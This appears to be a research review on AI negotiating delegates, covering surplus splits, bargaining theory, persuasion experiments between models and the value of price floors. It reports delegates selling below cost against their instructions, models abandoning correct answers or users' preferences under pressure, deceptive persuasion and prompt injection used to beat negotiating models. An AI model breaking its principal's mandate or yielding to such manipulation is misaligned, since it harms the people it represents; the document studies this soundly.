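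Other studies have found the same dependence on role. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic traded an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but did clearly worse as a buyer. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, and far worse than GPT-4.1, although the two had similar scores on general benchmarks.

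It is unclear where these profiles come from. The models' written reasoning offers some hints. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, GPT-5.2 wrote about fair splits and covering costs, and Qwen3-Max as a seller mostly added a margin to its costs. Deals closed in fewer than two and a half rounds when Qwen sold to the others, and took more than four when it bought from them. Training data, human feedback and safety tuning could all contribute. The three companies' models lean in different directions, so Liang and Xu rule out the explanation that training models to be agreeable makes them all favor buyers.

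The profiles do not depend much on talk, so a delegate that is soft on price is still soft when it can't use words. Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment with delegates that could only send numbers and accept or reject. The companies stayed in the same order, and five of the nine models showed no detectable change in how they split the surplus. One exception was GPT-5-mini, whose buyer's share in self-play rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. The agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4% without words, so language seems to help delegates close deals.

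### What patience explains

The discount factors in the prompts had the largest effect on how delegates split the surplus. Buyers got 70.9% on average when their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2% when the factors were reversed.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers explains the direction of this effect. Call the discount factors δ_B for the buyer and δ_S for the seller. Let x be the share the seller keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share the buyer keeps when it makes the offer. The seller should leave the buyer exactly what the buyer could get by refusing and making its own offer a round later, and the buyer should do likewise:

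1 − x = δ_B × y

1 − y = δ_S × x

Solving these gives

x = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_B × δ_S)

Suppose the seller makes the first offer in the 100/60 sale. If both discount factors are 0.9, the seller gets 52.6% of the surplus and the price is about 81. If the buyer's factor drops to 0.4, the price rises to 97.50, because the buyer has little to gain from waiting. If the seller's factor is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.9, the price is 66.25.

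The models' deals favored the side in the stronger position, but by much less than theory predicts. In the two lopsided cases in Liang and Xu's game, theory gives the buyer about 91% and 13% of the surplus, while the models reached 71% and 40%. All nine models pulled the outcome toward an even split, which helps the side in the weaker position, at least while both sides use models that do this.

Four factors in Liang and Xu's study (patience, capability tier, the buyer's demand and who goes first) together explain only 15.4% of the variation in shares. Liang and Xu report that patience explains 90%, but that is 90% of the 15.4%, or about 14% of the total variation. Capability explains about 1% of the total. The companies' different profiles are not among the four factors, so their effect is in the unexplained remainder, along with chance.

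The calculation also uses only self-play, where a stronger delegate always faces an equally strong counterpart, so it could not have detected exploitation of a weaker model. The small figure for capability is therefore compatible with the 17-point swing between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

A principal can easily change how patient its delegate is. Delegates exchange offers in seconds, so the discount factor in the prompt need not match how much the principal loses from delay. Liang and Xu varied the factor in the prompt but scored the results with the principal's true factor. When the true factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers with 0.9 in the prompt too. As buyers, however, five of the nine did better with a lower number, perhaps because they settled sooner. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine did better as sellers with 0.9 in the prompt. The best setting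 depends on the model and the role, so a principal would have to find it by testing.

This may work less well outside the laboratory. Liang and Xu told each delegate the other's discount factor, but a real counterpart would hear only a claim that anyone could make. They also did not test what happens if both principals exaggerate their patience. When they removed discounting from the prompts, negotiations lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, but the companies' ranking stayed the same.

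### Opening high and conceding in time

In December 2026, Yale publicized an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading AI models. The announcement, as relayed in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), did not name the models or the winner. The study is almost certainly *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which is by a mostly Yale team and has the same numbers of models and negotiations. The winner in that study was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

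Every model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings. In 400 of these, the buyer valued the item more than it cost the seller, so there was a surplus to divide. Each delegate knew only its own reservation price. The seller posted an asking price, and the two then had up to ten rounds. Averaged over all five opponents, the shares were:

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
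|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

The top two models are the same in both roles, which fits the view that more capable models win. Below them, the order depends on the role. DeepSeek-V3 was the third-best buyer but the worst seller, while Gemini-2.5-Flash was the worst buyer by a wide margin but practically tied for third as a seller.

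o3 stood out most for its asking price, which averaged 3.04 times its cost, while the other four asked for about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any other seller. Bergemann and colleagues measure the pace of concession as the fraction of a delegate's remaining room to concede that it gives up each round, and o3's pace as a seller was 0.55.

The 100/60 sale shows why the opening price can matter more than the pace of concessions. A seller that starts at 120 and halves the gap between its price and its floor of 60 each time drops to 90 and then 75. A seller with o3's averages starts at about 182 and drops to 115 and then 85. The second seller has made much larger concessions, but its price is still 10 higher than the first seller's.

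o3 closed 95.6% of possible deals as a seller, despite its extreme opening prices, and 98.0% as a buyer, the highest rate in each role. Bergemann and colleagues interpret its approach as price discrimination, or charging each buyer as much as that buyer will pay. By starting high and coming down in steps, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini-2.5-Flash but only 67.7% from another copy of itself.

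As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash did the opposite. It gave up 67% of its remaining room each round and had the shortest negotiations, averaging 5.72 rounds. Despite these quick concessions, it closed only 86.4% of possible deals, the lowest share of any buyer. It did especially badly on cheap items, where the margin for error was smaller. Holding out can also lose deals. Among sellers, Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded most slowly and had the lowest rate of completed sales, 91.7%.

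Several studies found that opening prices predict final prices. *The Illusion of Rationality* had models negotiate with themselves over randomly chosen valuations, and opening and final prices had a correlation of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures probably overstate the effect. The study rescaled both prices by the same two valuations, so they would appear correlated even if every opening price were 50 and every final price were 45. Liang and Xu compared actual payments separately for high and low demand, and found correlations between 0.48 and 0.73.

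The same self-play games showed a weakness in how models choose an opening price. Sellers' costs ranged from 20 to 40, but a large share of asking prices were 50 or another multiple of 5, regardless of the seller's cost. Buyers valued the item at 60 or more, so a seller that opened at 50 gave up at least 10 in possible profit before the buyer responded.

All of this evidence is correlational. The five or six models differ in many ways besides their openings, and a better model might open high and also do other things well. A small training experiment by Bergemann and colleagues comes closer to showing causation. They trained two small open models, Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. This roughly doubled the models' surplus share, though they closed fewer deals. Further training, in which they practiced against GPT-4.1, brought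 the deal rate back up but lost some of the extra surplus. Some of the initial gain may have come from learning to use the negotiation software properly. Even so, the models' size never changed, which suggests that a delegate can become a much better bargainer without moving up a tier.

### Knowing the other side's limit

A skilled bargainer should also be able to work out how far the counterpart will go. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TERMS-Bench, tested this with a computer-controlled counterpart. The researchers knew the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance, but the model had to infer them from the counterpart's offers and messages. All 13 models played the same 1,800 negotiations, so none had easier opponents.

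The ranking only loosely follows what a buyer of AI models might expect. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 69.4% of the surplus, ahead of its successor, Opus 4.7, with 66.0%. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B got 64.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 60.6%. These gaps are larger than the margins of error. A big difference in capability still showed in the results, with GPT-4o-mini getting 18.9%, about half as much as a simple program that conceded 30% of its remaining room each time.

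Accurate beliefs about the counterpart did not lead to better deals. Each model had to state its beliefs during the negotiation. Grok 4.20's were the most accurate, but it came ninth in surplus. None of the frontier models' beliefs became more accurate over ten rounds, although each offer provided new evidence.

The researchers then gave Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for its counterpart's hidden traits, which closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a near-ideal strategy. Telling it the actual traits closed the entire gap. For GPT-4o-mini, even the actual traits closed only about 2% of a much larger gap, because the model could not turn the information into better offers. A delegate that reveals its limit, as several buying delegates did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, is therefore at much greater risk against a strong counterpart than against a weak one.

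In some versions of the test, the wording of the counterpart's messages gave honest clues about its stance. All 13 models got less surplus in these versions than in matching versions without the clues, by up to 6.3 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that warm messages led the models to concede too much, while pressure made their bargaining erratic.

### Prompts, people and software

The models in these tournaments all worked from standard prompts, but real principals write their own. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition in which people designed and refined prompts for negotiating delegates. According to MIT Sloan, entrants came from over 40 countries, and every delegate faced the others in settings ranging from simple sales to contracts with many issues. The competition produced more than 180,000 negotiations.

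Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth in delegates was consistently associated with better outcomes. Aggressive delegates sometimes got strong terms but were more likely to end up with no deal.

This seems to conflict with o3's enormous asking prices and the poor results of the accommodating Gemini-2.5-Flash. The most likely explanation is that a delegate can be warm in tone without conceding much, even while it asks for three times its cost. o3 avoided deadlock by lowering its price in time. *TERMS-Bench* also suggests why warmth might help, since the models it tested conceded too much to counterparts that sounded friendly. Warmth may also help more in contracts with many issues, where each side gains by learning what the other cares about.

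Some successful tactics in the competition did not depend on politeness. Walsh lists prompt injection and step-by-step reasoning among the methods that could be highly effective. If a model can beat a better negotiator by inserting a line of hidden text, ranking models by their ordinary bargaining won't predict that result.

The person who writes the prompt also matters. Imas, Lee and Misra had different people instruct the same model. According to Liang and Xu's summary, the differences between those people carried over into the deals the model made for them and became larger. Someone who bargains badly may therefore write a prompt that leads even an excellent model to bargain badly.

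Most of these studies can't show whether the model or the prompt matters more. A study that varies only the prompt can show that prompts matter, but not how their effect compares with the model's. Anthropic varied both in Project Swap and found that the model made more difference, which fits the null result for aggressive instructions in Project Deal. But Project Swap compared Claude models using instructions that Anthropic had chosen, and hundreds of competitors who keep refining their prompts to win may find much better ones.

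The software around a model can also affect how well it negotiates. *PieArena* (2026) compares delegates in head-to-head play, drawing on over 25,000 transcripts of AI negotiations and 167 human sessions from a business school. Its main finding is that frontier delegates negotiate at the level of MBA students. The project also built a harness, a program that organizes how the model works through a negotiation. The harness is based on psychological research into how people form shared goals. A principal who compares only the bare models could therefore misjudge which delegate will do better.

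### Hard bargainers and broken limits

A bargaining style that wins surplus does not guarantee that a model will keep to its mandate. *TERMS-Bench* sorted models by how they opened and conceded, and no model changed category when its counterpart behaved differently. A model's category did little to predict whether it would respect its reservation price when no acceptable deal existed. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, bargained hardest when a deal was possible but sometimes breached its reservation price when one was not. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly in ordinary negotiations but kept to its reservation price when no deal was possible.

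More worryingly, some delegates in the Yale tournament sold at a loss, although their prompts forbade it and included a calculation to run before each decision. In 200 of the 600 listings, the item cost the seller more than it was worth to the buyer, so the right outcome was no deal. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations when o3 was the buyer, and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 9.5%.

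The published rates imply that GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash sold at a loss only to o3. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of cases with o3 and in 2.3% of cases averaged over all five buyers. Because 2.3% is exactly one fifth of 11.5%, it must have made no such sales to the other four. The same arithmetic holds for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Across the whole tournament, the rates imply 55 sales below cost in these listings, and o3 was the buyer in 50 of them.

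That pattern makes simple error a less likely explanation. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the losses to pressure from o3's aggressive bargaining, which would make this a case of relative robustness, since GPT-4.1 kept to its floor against the other four buyers but not against o3. o3 may also have continued hopeless negotiations after other buyers would have quit, giving the sellers more chances to make a mistake. Either way, a seller who had tested GPT-4.1 only against the other four buyers would have concluded that its floor was safe.

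## Persuasion between unequal models: the gap or the target's own weakness?

If delegates generally break their floors only for certain counterparts, as GPT-4.1 did for o3, a principal can't tell how reliable a delegate is without knowing which model it will face. But perhaps most delegates that give way would do so for any counterpart that keeps asking. We can't tell which is more common from the five buyers in the Yale tournament. Studies of persuasion between models address the question more directly. In these studies, one model argues with another, and researchers count how often the second changes its position.

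A model's *persuasive power* is how often it moves others from their position, and its *resistance* is how often it keeps its own position when others try to move it. Even a clever model could have one without the other.

### Two hypotheses

Let p be the chance that persuader i moves target j. It is convenient to work with the logit of p, which is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), because a logit can take any value. A chance of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of 1, and 27% has a logit of −1. The *gap model* is

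logit p = a(i) − r(j)

where a(i) is the persuader's power and r(j) is the target's resistance. The *target-only model* makes all persuaders equally good:

logit p = a − r(j)

A delegate has *absolute robustness* if it keeps to its mandate equally often against any counterpart. It has this if the target-only model is right, but only relative robustness if the gap model is right, because the rate then also depends on how strong the counterpart is.

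The rates in the next table are invented. They are based on assumed powers of 1, 0 and −1 for the three persuaders in the gap model, and 0 for all three in the target-only model. The assumed resistance is 0 for the weak target and 2 for the strong one.

| Persuader | Gap model, weak target | Gap model, strong target | Target-only model, weak target | Target-only model, strong target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
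| Strong | 73% | 27% | 50% | 12% |
| Middling | 50% | 12% | 50% | 12% |
| Weak | 27% | 5% | 50% | 12% |

The weak target gives way more often under both models, so that finding alone can't distinguish them. Within each column, the rate falls as the persuader gets weaker under the gap model but stays the same under the target-only model. A study that used only the middling persuader would find 50% and 12% either way. To tell the models apart, researchers need to test several persuaders with each of several targets.

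A single rating of the Elo type can't do this job. The formula for the expected score of A against B is equivalent to

logit p = (ln 10 / 400) × (R_A − R_B) ≈ 0.0058 × (R_A − R_B)

This has the form of the gap model, but it uses the same number R for both power and resistance, so it assumes that the best persuader is also the hardest to persuade. It also implies that a model would persuade its own copy exactly half the time. There is no reason to expect that, but adding a constant to the formula would fix it.

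The invented gap numbers happen to suit a single rating with such a constant, if the strong persuader and the strong target are the same model and likewise for the weak ones. The strong model is 2 ahead of the weak one in both power and resistance, so only the gap matters. A strong model persuades its own copy 27% of the time, and so does a weak one. More generally, if C is a model's capability,

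logit p = constant + α × C(i) − ρ × C(j)

where α is how much capability adds to power and ρ is how much it adds to resistance. A single rating requires α and ρ to be equal, and the target-only model sets α to zero. For a principal, the practical question is how large α is compared with ρ.

### Weak targets yield to almost anyone

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, ran a grid of this kind with seven models, from o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 down to small open models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Three of the seven can answer with or without reasoning first, which made ten versions. In the main test, the target had already answered a multiple-choice question correctly. The persuader then wrote one message arguing for a wrong answer, and the target answered again.

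The researchers ranked the models by mathematical ability. Weaker targets gave way more often regardless of the persuader, but weaker persuaders did not do noticeably worse. This held for almost all pairs, and the pattern was similar when the models argued about opinions. For example, Llama-3-8B talked DeepSeek-R1 out of a correct answer in 8.2% of cases, while Hunyuan-7B, another small model, did the same to Qwen2.5-7B in 46.3%.

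On this evidence ρ is large and α is close to zero, so the target-only model is nearly right. But the test gave skilled persuaders little chance to show their skill. Each could send only one message, so they couldn't ask the target what it was unsure about or answer its objections. They also all had the same instruction to assume that the wrong answer was true and explain why. Zhao and colleagues limit the conclusion to simple questions.

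The placement of the answers could also have distorted the rates. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D, so a target biased toward D would have looked easy to persuade. When the researchers swapped the two letters, the rates changed but the pattern across models remained.

The same target model gave way less often when it reasoned before answering, by an average of 3.4 percentage points against ordinary messages and 10.4 points against messages that included the persuader's reasoning. Asking a model without built-in reasoning to think step by step also reduced how often it gave way, but by less.

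Reasoning also made persuaders more effective, but only if they showed it. Attaching the reasoning to the message raised the success rate by 21 points on average. When the persuader reasoned privately and sent only its conclusions, the effect was −8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. A bargaining delegate could hardly share its reasoning, because that would usually reveal its floor. So in a negotiation, reasoning probably helps a delegate resist persuasion more than it helps it persuade.

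### Why targets give way

The extra 21 points might have come from better arguments. To check, Zhao and colleagues took messages that Hunyuan-7B had written to Qwen2.5-7B and replaced the reasoning with other text:

| Text in place of the reasoning | Target moved to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's real reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
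| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Padding moved the target almost as often as real reasoning did, and repeating the conclusion moved it more often. Longer padding also worked better, moving the target in 67.8% of cases at 1,000 tokens compared with 47.0% at 20. Repetition mattered less than it appears to in the table. When the researchers kept the total length fixed by filling the rest with padding, stating the conclusion once moved the target in about 73% of cases, and stating it ten times did not increase that rate.

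Content still mattered somewhat, since a message with another model's reasoning was less persuasive than one with no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory arguments. The target seems to have responded to contradictions but not to the absence of an argument.

The researchers also used attention weights to measure how strongly each token influenced Qwen2.5-7B's processing. In a sample case, each token of the conclusion received 0.63% of the attention in the final layer, compared with 0.03% for each token of the explanation. They warn that attention is not evidence of cause. Hiding the conclusion did make the target keep its original answer, but this may also remove the only mention of the wrong option.

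If a target responds to padding as much as to argument, it doesn't matter much who is arguing, because a script of a few lines can produce padding. This would explain why the persuader's ability made so little difference in the grid. It would also mean that a principal with a weak delegate can't rely on a counterpart's clumsiness for protection.

More recent persuaders show the same pattern. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared six persuaders, one of which made only trivial arguments. This naive persuader ranked first against one kind of language-model target and second against another, but last against a target that used a probabilistic model of a person's beliefs. The paper treats this result as a reason for caution about using language models as stand-ins for people. The result also suggests that a language model sent to negotiate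 could be swayed by trivial arguments.

Shopping delegates have a similar weakness, and exploiting it takes no argument. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which some models shop for customers and others sell for businesses such as restaurants and contractors. They found that shopping delegates across models were vulnerable to manipulation by businesses. All the models also had a severe bias towards the first proposal they received, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A business doesn't need a strong model to reply first, so the loss comes entirely from the shopper's own bias, as in the target-only model.

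But the padding result comes from a single pair of small models, and hardly anyone would choose Qwen2.5-7B as a delegate today. A more capable target might ignore padding and respond only to good arguments, in which case the persuader's skill could start to matter.

### Several rounds instead of one

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that the persuader mattered much more. Their targets rated a controversial claim on a seven-point scale, from strongly oppose to strongly support, before and after hearing from a persuader. Against the same target, Llama-3.1-8B, the average gain over three rounds ranged from 0.23 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 1.27 for DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-4o at 0.62 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.04. In a single round, no persuader gained more than 0.23 points.

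They also tried other targets, and their results for the weakest and strongest persuaders can be combined into a small grid:

| Target | Llama-3.2-3B persuades, one round | DeepSeek-R1 persuades, one round | Llama-3.2-3B persuades, three rounds | DeepSeek-R1 persuades, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.48 | 1.34 | 1.81 |

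In one round, replacing the tiny persuader with DeepSeek-R1 adds 0.10 to 0.27 points, while replacing the toughest target with the softest adds more than 1.2. The target matters far more, as in Zhao's single-message test. Over three rounds, the better persuader adds 0.26 to 1.06 points, about as much as the choice of target does.

The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. A skilled persuader can adapt during a conversation but not within a single message. Negotiations are conversations, so the three-round results are probably the better guide to them.

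The grid also gives some support to the idea that a persuader's skill matters most when the target is hard to persuade. The 3B model did not shift Llama-3.1-8B in one round and shifted it only a little in three, whereas DeepSeek-R1 shifted it by more than a point. Both persuaders shifted Mistral-7B a lot. Neither of the two simple models fits this exactly, because the advantage of the better persuader depends on the target. The order of the targets also depends on the persuader. Llama-3.1-8B resists the 3B model best, but over three rounds Qwen2.5-7B resists DeepSeek-R1 better than Llama-3.1-8B does.

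The three targets are almost the same size, so the large differences in their resistance must come from how their developers trained them. Size also made little difference to persuasive power within one model family. Over three rounds, Llama-3.3-70B gained 0.44 as a persuader and Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.42. Training had a larger effect. When Cheng and You rewarded the 3B model for successful persuasion, its gain against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to that of a model more than twenty times its size. The trained model also improved against the two targets it had not practiced on.

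Newer evidence from a different setting also suggests that the persuader matters. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models argue legal disputes before other models acting as judges. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time. All the judges were persuadable to some extent, but some responded much more than others to which model was arguing.

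### Persuaders that resist badly, and persuaders that refuse

In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and three small open models to test whether better persuaders also resist persuasion better, in which case one rating would be enough for both. Each model tried to convince the others and a copy of itself of a false fact. GPT-4o resisted far better than the rest, but other models were more persuasive. Falcon-3-7B was the best at persuading less resistant listeners, such as itself and Qwen-2.5-7B, while Qwen was the best at persuading the more resistant GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

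The kind of argument that persuades a model can change from one claim to the next. GPT-4o came to accept that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris, not Munich, when the message appealed to scholarly authority, but not when it gave many plausible arguments. For the claim that the Royal Society of British Artists uses Thai as its official language, giving many arguments worked and appealing to authority failed. A delegate's resistance is therefore an average over many kinds of pressure, and a counterpart that can try several may do better than that average suggests.

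Llama-3.1-8B was a poor persuader in this test, which Ju and colleagues attribute to its cautious safety training. This is a problem for any measure of persuasive power, because a model that won't argue for a falsehood gets the same low score as one that argues for it badly.

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Every test that needed a target used GPT-4.1-mini, so the results measure power to persuade, not resistance to persuasion. They compared each test's ranking of the models with a ranking by general capability, using a correlation that is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

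More capable models were better at changing the target's opinion on a social or political claim (a correlation of 0.90). They appeared worse at making the target believe a false fact (−0.57), mainly because they often declined to argue for it. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but in 64% of its messages it corrected the false claim it was supposed to defend. When it did defend the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

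So a measured success rate is roughly

measured rate = share of attempts the model really makes × success rate when it tries

GPT-5.6 Sol tried 36% of the time and succeeded in 91% of those attempts, so it scores about 33%. A model that always tried and had the median success rate, 63%, would score almost twice as high, despite being much less able.

Which of the two figures matters to a principal depends on what the counterpart is willing to do. Models don't refuse to ask for a lower price, so ability is probably the better guide in ordinary haggling, and it rises with capability. But a counterpart might refuse to invent a rival offer. In the test closest to taking someone's money, the model played a con artist and tried to get a donation from a target with $100. How models ranked on this test had almost no relation to their capability (−0.04), and Claude Fable 5.1 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B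 refused nearly every time. The principal on the other side has no control over this protection, because it depends on the counterpart's developer.

The gap model assumes that each persuader has the same level of power whatever the target. Dementaviciute and colleagues reran two of the tests on a small sample with a Claude model as the target, and the persuaders ranked in a similar order, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. This supports the assumption fairly well, at least for those two tests.

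There is less evidence on resistance, and it is older. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B changed their decisions in almost half of a set of moral dilemmas, while the other models mostly kept theirs. This agrees with Zhao's grid, but all these models are now obsolete.

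### Current models in a negotiation

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent comparison of models. In one test, two delegates had to agree on a meeting time for their users. When both negotiated normally, they nearly always settled on a time acceptable to both. The researchers then told one delegate to persuade the other to accept its own user's preferred time. As the target, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up the slot in 1% of these runs, Gemma-4-31B in 47% and GPT-5.4 mini in 62%.

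Six models took turns as the persuader. The researchers scored each result as 1 if the persuader got its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable compromise and 0 for a costly time or no meeting. The next table gives the change in the persuader's average score compared with normal negotiation, leaving out runs in which it made false claims:

| Persuader | Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Against Gemma-4-31B | Against GPT-5.4 mini |
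|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.45 | +0.36 | +0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.44 | +0.24 | +0.25 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −0.26 | +0.14 | +0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.20 | 0.00 | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.21 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.50 | −0.03 | +0.11 |

Each figure comes from about 40 runs with persuasion and 40 without, so small differences mean little, but the choice of target clearly matters most. The change ranges from −0.31 against Sonnet to +0.24 against GPT-5.4 mini when averaged over the six persuaders, but only from −0.14 for Grok to +0.10 for Gemini when averaged over the three targets. The persuader did matter a lot against Gemma, where Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.36 and Claude Opus 4.6 gained nothing.

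The negative numbers come from cases where the target held out. Sonnet offered a compromise in 94% of the persuasion runs, but the persuader often turned it down, and 62% of the runs ended without a meeting. Insisting worked very well for Gemini against the two softer targets and badly against Sonnet. Some of the apparent persuasive power here may simply be a refusal to compromise.

None of the six persuaders got far with Sonnet, but its 1% rate is weak evidence of absolute robustness, because a grid can hardly detect differences in persuasive power at such low rates. On the logit scale, the step from 0.5% to 1.5% is as large as the step from 25% to 50%. A stronger persuader might have tripled its chances against Sonnet, and a few dozen runs would not have shown it. This makes little difference to a principal arranging one meeting, but it could matter to a firm whose delegate handles thousands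 of negotiations.

Sonnet's resistance also depended on the kind of pressure. When Smith and colleagues told the persuaders to deceive, Sonnet gave up the slot in 53% of runs, compared with 82% for Gemma and 84% for GPT-5.4 mini. A principal who had tested Sonnet only against honest arguments would have badly overestimated its resistance.

Skill at bargaining does not guarantee resistance to persuasion either. Gemma-4-31B, which outscored GPT-5.5 on *TERMS-Bench*, gave up its user's slot in nearly half of the persuasion runs here, though the two tests differ in many ways.

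### From a changed answer to a broken mandate

Most of this evidence is about answers and opinions, not mandates. A target that changes its answer to a quiz question may be acting sensibly, because the other participant might be right. In Zhao's test, the wrong answer came from a fellow participant with no apparent reason to mislead. But a seller's delegate has good reason to discount what the buyer tells it, because the buyer clearly wants a lower price.

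Persuasion rates could also overestimate or underestimate how often a delegate breaks its mandate, because a delegate's beliefs can change without affecting what it does, and its actions can change without a change in belief. A delegate told not to sell below 90 could come to agree that 90 is an unreasonable price and still follow its instructions. It could also sell at 82 without having changed its mind about anything, for example because it lost track of its floor in a long exchange.

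These figures may be too high for a delegate with a clear mandate. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, models held on to facts better than to opinions. The 2024 study of moral dilemmas found persuasion largely ineffective when the right choice was clear. Cheng and You point to a theoretical reason. In economic models of persuasion, new information has the most effect on a listener who is already close to switching from one action to another. A delegate told to get "around 90 if possible" is therefore easier to sway with an offer of 85 than one told never to sell below 90.

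A plain price floor also makes lying less useful. The right meeting time depends on facts about the other user's calendar, which the delegate may have no way to check. But the delegate can tell that an offer of 82 is below a floor of 90 whatever the buyer claims, so the buyer would have to attack the instruction itself.

On the other hand, a single-message test misses the effect of repeated attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

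chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt at persuasion has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 18%. Real attempts are not independent. A delegate that has refused nine times may be more likely to refuse again, or more likely to give in. But a software counterpart can easily keep sending messages, so even a low success rate per message could be a problem in a long negotiation.

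A proper test would give many delegates the same price floor, match each with many counterparts, and count the sales below that floor. The Yale tournament comes close, although it had a different purpose. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash made 42 of the 50 sales below cost to o3 in listings with no surplus. Most of the losses needed both a particular buyer and one of two particular sellers, so the result reflects both sides of the gap. Fixing the number of offers in advance would show how much of o3's effect came from better arguments and how much from persistence.

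## Is a commitment only as firm as the counterpart is weak?

If delegates keep their floors against some buyers but not others, as GPT-4.1 did in the Yale tournament, a seller who announces a floor is making a promise whose reliability depends on who is buying. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. The delegate itself keeps the mandate. The limit is an instruction that the model may or may not follow.
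2. How often the model follows it depends on its resistance compared with the counterpart's persuasive power.
3. Nothing outside the model would stop a deal that breaks the limit.
4. The counterpart knows how the two sides compare, or can guess well enough to decide whether to push.

If all these premises are true, a floor of 90 is a firm commitment against a weak counterpart and closer to an asking price against a strong one. But each premise is true of only some delegates, and even when all of them hold, a floor that the delegate sometimes breaks can still be quite valuable.

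### What a contested floor is worth

Suppose the seller in the 100/60 sale tells the delegate not to go below 90, and the buyer knows this. The buyer can pay 90 at once or contest the floor. If the seller's delegate gives way, the price falls to the even split of 80. If it holds, the buyer pays 90 after all and also bears a delay cost of 2. Let h be the chance that the delegate holds. Contesting then costs the buyer an average of

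80 × (1 − h) + 92 × h = 80 + 12h

This is less than 90 whenever h is below 5/6, or about 83%.

Under the gap model, a delegate with resistance r facing a counterpart with persuasive power a holds with probability

h = 1 / (1 + e^(a − r))

A delegate with a resistance of 3 holds its floor 88% of the time against an opponent with a power of 1, so the buyer does better to pay the floor price of 90. Against a power of 2, the delegate holds only 73% of the time, and the buyer contests the floor. The seller then gets 87.3 on average, ignoring the seller's cost of delay. That is 7.3 more than an even split, compared with 10 more if the floor always held.

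A delegate may also concede too much once it gives way. If the price drops to 70, a contested floor is worth

90h + 70 × (1 − h) − 80 = 20h − 10

compared with an even split. This is negative when h is below one half, so the seller would have done better with no floor and a delegate that split the difference. The buyer also has more to gain, and contests unless the delegate holds at least 10 times in 11. For a delegate with a resistance of 3:

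| Counterpart's power | Chance the floor holds | Floor's value if giving way means 80 | Floor's value if giving way means 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 88% | 10 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 73% | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 50% | 5.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 2.7 | −4.6 |

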